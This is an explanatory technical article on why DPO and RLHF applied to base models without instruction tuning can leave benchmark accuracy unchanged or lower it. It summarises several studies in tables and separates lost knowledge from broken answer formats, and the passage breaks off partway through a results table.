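# Why preference optimisation can lower the benchmark accuracy of weak base models

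## What do preference optimisation and a weak base model mean?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. The best-known are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method from 2023. Developers normally apply preference optimisation late, to a model that already answers questions in a usable form. Some researchers have applied it much earlier, to a base model, which has gone through only the first stage of training and has not learned to follow instructions. This often brings little gain and sometimes lowers the model's scores on standard tests.

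### How a base model handles a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. This objective is the same for questions as for any other text.

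Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "What is the capital of France?", a base model might add similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a model with instruction training responds that the capital of France is Paris. The base model's continuation is perfectly good by the standard of pretraining, because questions in documents often come in lists.

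A base model can lack this skill without lacking the knowledge. Lambert also prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output correctly began with George W. Bush, but continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-following model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

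The skill also comes in degrees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, compares the base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The researchers asked both models what a list in a short piece of code was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer, while InstructGPT wrote an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the contrast but did not handpick the outputs, and they reported that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time.

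The skill also includes stopping at the right point. A model's vocabulary contains an end-of-sequence token, and generation runs until the model produces it or reaches a length limit. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that developers append this token to every pretraining text. A base model has therefore learned it as a marker for the end of a document rather than the end of a reply.

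Chat models use a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each message ends and whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The formatted prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its reply from there until it produces the end-of-response token. A base model has usually had no training on these markers. In one of Lambert's exercises, the reader trains a base model with one billion parameters on about 10,000 human-written examples and prints its output every 50 steps. Before this training, the output wanders, echoes the prompt and contains broken versions of the template's markers. A few hundred steps later, the model gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them where it should.

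### The usual order of training

That exercise is an example of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the second stage of the usual sequence, after pretraining and before preference optimisation. SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data, so that the model trains to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Trainers commonly leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions.

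Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the SFT stage, which used some 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the resulting models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The final reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In 2024, the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 on around a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The leading models of 2026 go through many more rounds of training.

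SFT presents one response and raises the probability of each of its tokens, while preference optimisation compares whole responses, so it also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Lambert holds that this relative signal needs a strong starting point. He writes that most of the pipeline cannot run without basic instruction-following ability. This is a practitioner's rule rather than an experimental result, and he allows that current base models can learn some mathematics directly by reinforcement learning.

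### Preference pairs and the reward model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). In the original recipe, both responses come from the model that has just finished SFT, and a person picks the better one. In most popular public datasets today, a strong language model judges the responses, which often come from several other models.

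To turn such choices into something a model can train on, researchers need a theory of how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

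The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so the model captures which response is better and by how much, but not whether either is good.

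A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to assign high probability to the observed choices. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected response's score.

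Preference labels are noisy even under good conditions. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the people whose labels they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with just under 70%. The responses being compared mostly came from instruction-trained models, so these figures reflect the noise in comparing two attempts at an answer.

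### The RLHF objective

In RLHF the model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, generates responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

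The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point.

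*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy whose responses differ too much from that text can get high scores for bad ones. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

In the standard recipe, the reference model is the SFT model, so the penalty for moving away from it keeps the policy close to a model that answers questions. If a developer skips SFT, the base model becomes the reference, and the same penalty keeps the policy close to a model that continues documents.

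### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their derivation is short. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is known exactly:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, which is why nobody uses this formula directly. Solving for the reward gives

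$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the preference probability in terms of two language models, and fitting it to the data gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

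Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model, so $h(y)$ is the response's gain in log-probability over that model. $\beta$ is the coefficient from the RLHF objective, $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin.

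DPO rewards the policy for raising the log-probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the first step the policy and reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair, regardless of how good the responses are. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the margin becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, the margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

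Pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round get a large weight in the update, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model.

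In the original DPO method, Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they have one. Otherwise, they first train a model to reproduce the chosen responses and use that. They say this brings the reference closer to the distribution the preference data came from. In effect, they add an SFT stage, so applying DPO to an untouched base model departs from the method they described.

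### Three meanings of "weak"

People call a base model weak for at least three reasons. It may have few parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. It may have little knowledge or reasoning ability, because it is small or because its pretraining data were limited. Or it may be unable to follow instructions, which requires treating a prompt as a request, answering in the required form and stopping when the answer is complete.

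Comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT shows that a larger model does not necessarily follow instructions better. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human judges preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had the same architecture and 175 billion parameters. This result measures people's preferences and does not show that the smaller model knew more. The same project also reported an alignment tax, a drop in scores on some academic tests after the training.

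The same data show that instruction-following is distinct from knowledge. Judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so whatever ability they brought out must already have been in GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the whole procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This argument is plausible at that ratio, but weaker for the reasoning models of 2026, whose developers use far more compute after pretraining.

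In the third sense, the one at issue here, a base model is weak if it cannot reliably follow instructions, whatever its size or knowledge. In practice the three weaknesses often occur together. Barolo notes that very small models lack both reasoning ability and knowledge of the world, and small models are also the ones that a research group can afford to train many times. Preference optimisation may therefore give a bad result on a small base model because of any of these three weaknesses. Telling them apart requires comparisons that hold two of the three fixed, such as the same base model with and without SFT.

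### How benchmarks measure accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The rule matters a great deal for a model that cannot follow instructions, because the two common ways of measuring accuracy require different things of the model.

The first method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options for a question, either as letters such as "B" or as the full text of each answer. The most probable option counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For example, a base model might give 10% to "B", 5% to each of the other letters and the remaining 75% to starting a new line. It scores a point if B is correct, even though it would most likely not have written an answer.

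In the second method, the model generates a response and a program searches the text for the answer. The prompt may specify a closing phrase. For example, the Allen Institute's instructions for Tülu 3 require the response to end with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in parentheses. If the program can't find an answer, the response counts as wrong, even if the model is able to answer the question. Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply when the expected format doesn't match the way a model writes. So probability comparison is more common for base models, while generation is standard after instruction training. Researchers who test the same model before and after instruction training have to choose one method or report both.

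Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from school level to professional level, and evaluators score it by either method.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, where a program checks the final number in a written solution.
- IFEval tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword, so it measures compliance more than knowledge.
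- AlpacaEval has a language model compare responses to open-ended prompts with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the judge prefers them. It measures preference, and a higher score does not imply more correct answers.

Small differences on any of these need careful interpretation. The team behind Olmo 3, a later model family from the Allen Institute, found that scores on most evaluations of instruction-trained reasoning models have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points across runs with the same setup, and a different prompt or sampling setting can change a score more.

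A fall in MMLU after preference optimisation could mean that the model lost knowledge, that its answers no longer fit the format the scorer expects, or that random variation lowered the score. The label on a preference pair records which of two responses better serves a request, and whoever applied the label understood the request. It is unclear what that label can teach a model that cannot understand the request.

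## Does preference optimisation lower scores when instruction tuning is missing?

Preference optimisation without instruction tuning sometimes lowers scores, but researchers use words like "degradation" for several different results. Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test and reaches 55 after instruction tuning. If preference optimisation alone takes the base model to 30, that is a true decline. If the score stays at 40, there is no gain. If it rises to 48, the model has improved, but less than it would have with instruction tuning. Telling these cases apart requires the base model's original score, which many studies leave out.

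The most useful comparisons change only the starting model, for example by running the same DPO training with the same data on a base model and on its instruction-tuned version.

### The same training on base and instruction-tuned models

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) is the most extensive comparison of this kind. The researchers ran over 300 experiments on four models with seven billion parameters each. These were the base models LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B and their instruction-tuned counterparts, Vicuna-v1.3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers applied SFT and DPO separately to each model. "Parameter-efficient" refers to LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and to QLoRA, a version that saves memory by storing weights at lower precision.

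The data came from two datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, each with a helpful part and a harmless part. Many of the "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF decline to answer, while those in BeaverTails are more informative. Each run lasted 700 steps with 16 examples per step, or about 11,000 examples.

The researchers measured MMLU accuracy and the AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 on 805 prompts. They also used Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks on which an answer counts only if it matches the expected text exactly. The QLoRA results for the two Mistral models, in per cent, were as follows:

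| Training | Base: MMLU | Base: BBH | Base: AlpacaEval | Instruct: MMLU | Instruct: BBH | Instruct: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 39.5 | not given | 53.5 | 38.5 | not given |
| BeaverTails helpful, SFT | 58.9 | 41.7 | 7.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 | 8.1 |
| BeaverTails helpful, DPO | 59.4 | 41.8 | 3.6 | 53.5 | 38.2 | 15.3 |
| BeaverTails harmless, SFT | 58.3 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 51.8 | 36.6 | 7.7 |
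| BeaverTails harmless, DPO | 59.0 | 40.2 | 4.0 | 52.9 | 39.2 | 13.0 |
| HH-RLHF helpful, SFT | 57.1 | 40.8 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF helpful, DPO | 58.3 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 8.9 |
| HH-RLHF harmless, SFT | 55.4 | 40.2 | 0.9 | 50.7 | 35.6 | 2.2 |
| HH-RLHF harmless, DPO | 48.4 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 52.7 | 37.8 | 4.7 |

After training on BeaverTails data, base Mistral scored higher on AlpacaEval with SFT than with DPO, while the instruct version scored higher with DPO. The base model won 3.6% to 4.0% of comparisons after DPO and 7.1% to 7.3% after SFT. On the helpful data, it won about 29 comparisons after DPO and 57 after SFT. The instruct version won 13.0% to 15.3% after DPO and 7.7% to 8.1% after SFT.

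The pattern holds fairly well. Across both model families, both datasets and the additional LoRA runs, DPO beat SFT on AlpacaEval in all 12 comparisons that started from an instruction-tuned model. Of the 12 that started from a base model, DPO won two, practically tied one and lost nine.

SFT and DPO ran with different learning rates, and their added matrices differed in size and position, so the gap between the two methods on a single model partly reflects those choices. These differences can't easily explain why the order reverses between starting models, since the settings were the same for all four. A bigger problem is that there are no scores from before either method was applied. The AlpacaEval results show that base Mistral scored lower after DPO than after SFT, but it is unclear whether DPO raised or lowered its original score, or how much of the instruct model's 15.3% was already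 there.

### Accuracy mostly held, with one exception

The tables include the untrained Mistral models for MMLU and BBH. After DPO on BeaverTails with QLoRA, base Mistral scored 59.0% to 59.4% on MMLU, compared with 59.0% before training. Differences this small are best read as no change. SFT lowered the base model's MMLU score in every run, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, so DPO usually preserved the score better. Base Mistral also stayed ahead of the instruct version, which scored 53.5% before any of this training.

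The exception was the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where DPO lowered base Mistral's accuracy from 59.0% to 48.4% on MMLU and from 39.5% to 14.9% on BBH. After the same training, the instruct version lost less than a point on each benchmark. This is the study's clearest evidence that DPO can lower a base model's accuracy while barely affecting that of an instruction-tuned one.

The researchers attribute the loss to overfitting on lower-quality data. Responses that decline to answer could plausibly teach a model to avoid questions in general, including those on a benchmark. But SFT on the same dataset left base Mistral's BBH score at 40.2%, slightly above its score before fine-tuning. So the data alone do not explain the drop, which appeared only when a base model was trained on this dataset with DPO.

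LLaMA-1 shows a similar pattern, though its results have no untrained row. After DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF it scored 22.3% on BBH, against 31.6% after SFT. For Vicuna the order was again reversed, with 33.1% after DPO and 31.4% after SFT. The differences on BeaverTails were smaller:

| Model and BeaverTails data | MMLU: SFT | MMLU: DPO | BBH: SFT | BBH: DPO | AlpacaEval: SFT | AlpacaEval: DPO |
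|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, helpful | 35.5 | 33.9 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-1, harmless | 34.1 | 32.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna, helpful | 44.9 | 46.5 | 34.8 | 35.5 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Vicuna, harmless | 45.3 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers write that DPO degrades weaker base models like LLaMA-1 "in contrast to SFT". The figures support that comparison, but not the stronger claim that DPO made LLaMA-1 worse than it was before training.

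Base Mistral also showed a true decline on a measure other than accuracy, the toxicity of its output. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and used a separate model to score the output, with higher scores for less toxic text. Base Mistral began at 1.3. DPO with QLoRA on BeaverTails, the dataset that had left its accuracy intact, lowered its score to −3.7 with the harmless data and −9.4 with the helpful data. The instruct version improved in both cases. Base Mistral did improve after DPO on HH-RLHF, reaching 3.2 with either part, even though that dataset had severely lowered its BBH score.

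### Is a base model a poor implicit reward model?

In DPO the policy itself serves as the reward model. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* suggests that these results occur because a base model cannot represent the reward well, so DPO can do little until SFT has prepared the model.

The experiments do not test this hypothesis directly. A direct test would measure how often each model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, before and during training. The hypothesis also needs to be more precise. The reward margin starts at zero for every model, so any weakness of base models must lie in what they learn from the pairs.

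The paper also describes the weakness inconsistently. It says in one passage that base models struggle most with specific preferences such as harmlessness, and in another that they struggle with broad preferences such as helpfulness. The toxicity scores on BeaverTails fell further after training on the helpful data, which counts against the first description, while the collapse on BBH followed training on harmless data, which counts against the second.

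### Tasks where skipping SFT did no harm

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested the value of the SFT stage more directly. They applied DPO in three set-ups:

- to a version of Mistral-7B that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 generated conversations
- to base Mistral-7B, with no SFT
- to Mistral-7B-Instruct, also without further SFT.

All three used UltraFeedback, a dataset with 63,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained all the weights for one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate. Their results, in per cent, look quite different from what the need for SFT would suggest:

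| Task | SFT only | SFT, then DPO | DPO on the base model | DPO on the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.8 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 43.7 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 68.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 43.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
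| Reasoning (mean of seven tests) | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 70.3 |

The mean of 68.3 comes from the seven individual scores, since the paper's printed average of 65.64 does not match them.

DPO on the base model beat SFT followed by DPO on 11 of the 12 individual tests and trailed by 0.6 points on the other, a test of formal fallacies. On GSM8K, it led by more than five points. That advantage reversed with IPO, a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting. With IPO, the base model scored 19.9% on GSM8K without SFT and 31.3% with it.

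The instruct model's column is less informative about SFT because that model is version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base model is version 0.1, so the two may differ in more than instruction tuning. The instruct model's large lead on TruthfulQA may have existed before DPO.

The study has no scores for the base Mistral model, so the remaining columns can be explained in two ways. DPO may have improved the base model, or it may have barely changed these scores while SFT on UltraChat lowered them. The second explanation fits the small but consistent MMLU losses after SFT in the Mila experiments, and the low learning rate makes it more plausible. In either case, skipping SFT did no visible harm on most of these tests.

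The test format probably contributed. The prompts for most tasks included worked examples, with five each for GSM8K and MMLU and 25 for ARC, one of the reasoning tests. Such examples can help a base model that has had no instruction training, as they helped GPT-3.

On MT-Bench, a conversation test of 160 questions in which GPT-4 marks each response out of ten, Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO and IPO without SFT scored below SFT alone, while two other methods, KTO and CPO, roughly matched it. So the same base model, trained on the same pairs with the same method, did better than the SFT model on mathematics but worse in conversation.

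### Conversation quality and the SFT stage

The MT-Bench result agrees with earlier work on the same base model, Mistral-7B. *Zephyr* (2023) introduced a chat model built on it and included an ablation, which removes parts of the training to see what each contributes. The ablation compared combinations of SFT and DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The combined version used SFT followed by one epoch, or full pass, of DPO on UltraFeedback. According to Saeidi and colleagues, this work highlighted the need for SFT before DPO.

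The final Zephyr model was trained with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, well ahead of the best seven-billion-parameter models trained with only SFT. DPO evidently helped a good deal once the model could hold a conversation. Like AlpacaEval, MT-Bench measures a judge's opinion, so the ablation concerns conversational quality rather than accuracy.

Feng and Pilanci (2026) later reached the same conclusion in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, but with less direct evidence. They proposed COALA, which leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on top of it, and compared it with DPO on six models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (eight billion). They write that DPO alone often fails to surpass a large SFT-trained model and needs to start from an SFT model to be effective.

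The published scores do not isolate the effect of missing instruction tuning, because the DPO runs in the main comparisons started from SFT models. In those runs, DPO did far better than SFT on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of AlpacaEval. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a set of tutoring conversations, its length-corrected score was 10.9% after SFT and 40.7% after DPO.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, DPO scored below SFT in nine of 15 cases across five models and three datasets, even with an SFT start. Dolphin, which was already instruction-tuned before the experiment, was the only model for which DPO never scored below SFT. That matches the pattern in the Mila study, but each score averages only 20 questions per judge. Feng and Pilanci were also presenting a competitor to DPO, so their conclusions about DPO would be more convincing with a published table of runs with and without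 SFT.

The amount of SFT may also matter. *From SFT to RL* (2026) found that more epochs of SFT improved the results of later preference training, especially with DPO, in models trained to detect software vulnerabilities.

### Studies that include the untrained model

One of the few comparisons with all four relevant versions uses a very small model. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M, Meta's 350-million-parameter base model, on HH-RLHF. A separate reward model scored the responses to 50 harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones. Pant then inspected examples and set thresholds for what counted as harmless or helpful.

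| Version | Harmless responses | Helpful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

DPO alone more than doubled the rate of helpful responses, though it remained below SFT. The rate of harmless responses fell from 42% for the untrained model to 36%, but with 50 prompts that is a difference of three responses, which is weak evidence of a true decline. The average reward on the same prompts rose slightly, from −3.60 to −3.58. Pant also notes that the untrained model often produced empty or irrelevant text, which can make a model look less harmful than it is.

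The training was also unequal. SFT ran for two epochs, while DPO ran for one epoch with LoRA. The combined version went through both, so part of its advantage may come from longer training. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that DPO alone can make a tiny base model more helpful, but weak evidence that it makes one more harmful.

Newer base models have fared better. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied DPO to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. A language model compared their outputs with human-written references. On questions from an engineering forum, Llama's win rate rose from 54.6% for the base model to 60.7% after DPO alone and 64.0% after SFT and DPO. DPO therefore improved Llama even without SFT, although the win rate was about three points lower than with both stages.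 Olmo hardly changed, winning 60.7% of comparisons as a base model, 60.3% after DPO alone and 60.0% after both stages.

In one test, SFT followed by DPO did worse than DPO alone. The researchers trained Llama to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. The untrained model won 16.0% of comparisons. DPO alone raised this to 58.1%, but SFT followed by DPO reached only 38.3%. The benefit of SFT evidently depends on whether its data resemble the eventual task.

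### How often scores truly fall

Only the base Mistral experiments in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* can be used to count how many set-ups scored below the untrained model on accuracy benchmarks. They cover seven DPO set-ups, including the LoRA runs and one that mixed helpful and harmless data. One set-up scored much lower than the untrained model on both MMLU and BBH. Of the other six, two lost less than a point on MMLU and four stayed level or rose slightly, while all six rose on BBH.

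Declines were more common on the toxicity test, where five of the seven set-ups left base Mistral below its starting score. All five used BeaverTails. In Pant's experiment, harmlessness fell by three responses out of 50. Of the three comparisons from Karouzos and colleagues, two showed clear gains and one showed almost no change.

A lack of improvement is much more common than a drop. It appears in most of the AlpacaEval comparisons that start from a base model, and in the MT-Bench results for DPO without SFT. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) likewise reports little or no improvement when DPO starts directly from the smaller Llama 3 base models. These counts don't give a general rate, because the runs share models and datasets and were not chosen to be representative. But they suggest that DPO on a base model usually leaves accuracy roughly unchanged and improves conversational skill less than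 SFT would.

The one large accuracy loss was more than twice as large on BBH as on MMLU. On BBH, only an exact match counts as correct.

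## Does a lower benchmark score mean lost knowledge or a broken answer format?

Base Mistral's fall on BBH could therefore come from lost knowledge, from answers in the wrong form, or from both.

### One correct answer, scored in different ways

Suppose a test question is "A café has 6 trays with 7 cups on each. How many cups are there?" A strict GSM8K scorer looks for the final number after a row of hash signs. Before preference optimisation, the model calculates 6 × 7 = 42, writes "42" after the hash signs, and gets the point. Afterwards, it writes "There are 42 cups in total!" The answer is still right, but the scorer marks it wrong because the hash signs are missing.

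Now suppose the same item is multiple choice, with the options 36, 42, 48 and 54. If the scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and 42 is still the most probable, the answer is still marked correct. The model multiplies as well as before, but its score has dropped, and only on the first version of the test.

A lenient scorer that takes the last number in the response would accept the café answer, but it makes other mistakes. A base model might reach 42 and then invent a second question about 5 trays, so the last number would belong to the wrong problem. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) includes a real example from GSM8K, in which the response gave the correct answer, 91, but the scorer took 10 because it came later in the sentence.

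*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested Selective DPO, which trains only on the easier half of the preference pairs, on a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through SFT. GSM8K accuracy fell from 40.7% to 14.5%, while MMLU barely changed, from 59.8% to 59.3%. The paper reports that the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style, without the required marker. It also attributes the drop to the missing difficult pairs, which contained much of the mathematics.

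Without a count of correct answers given in the wrong form, it's hard to say how much of the drop came from lost knowledge and how much from a broken answer format. Adding back some harder pairs raised GSM8K accuracy to 28.6%, but that might have restored mathematical skill, the format or both. Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost less than two points on GSM8K or gained slightly after training with the same method.

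Option probabilities aren't a pure measure of knowledge either. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat scored 34.9% on MMLU when graded by first-token probabilities and 43.1% when graded by its written answers. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, the figures were 30.2% and 50.8%. A chat model may open with "The correct answer is", in which case the probabilities of the option letters at the first position mean little. Instruction training can therefore lower a first-token MMLU score without any loss of knowledge.

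### Measuring both kinds of damage in one model

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tracked format errors and wrong answers separately while training Qwen3.5-4B. The study shows how to measure the damage from preference optimisation, but it can't show what happens to a raw base model because the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 862 examples about US company filings.

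The training combined a length-normalised form of DPO with an SFT term. Length normalisation replaces the log-probability of a whole response with the average per token:

$$\ell_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. With $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the same average under the reference model, the reward margin $m$ and the loss are

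$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\ell_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\ell_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The last term is the SFT part, which keeps the chosen response likely. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ were 0.5.

Of the 549 training pairs, 378 set a long analytical answer against a shortened copy without its figures and dates. The other 171 set a correct tool call, a structured request to another program, against one with the wrong tool name. Yuan trained the model eight times with different random seeds, for 180 steps each, and tested it on three tasks with 160 items each:

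- Extraction: put a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a filing date into JSON, a text format that programs can read.
- JSON calls: choose a tool and write its arguments.
- Label routing: reply with exactly one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference if the sample is too small, so Yuan used equivalence tests with a tolerance of five points. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change, across seeds and across items, both lay entirely within that tolerance and at least seven of the eight seeds also stayed within it. Yuan fixed this plan after pilot runs with two seeds and before running the other six, although the only evidence for those dates is Yuan's own records.

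| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | 90% interval across items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Preserved |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Label routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Large loss |

The small loss on JSON calls came mostly from wrong content. Of the 45 new errors across the eight runs, 35 had the right tool but the wrong ticker, seven had the wrong tool and only three broke the format.

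Label routing had both problems. The table below gives averages over the eight runs at successive points in training. The last column, accuracy among parseable answers, can be calculated from the other figures.

| Point in training | Accuracy | Format errors | Wrong but valid labels | Accuracy among parseable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 85.3% |
| Margin about 1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | 82.2% |
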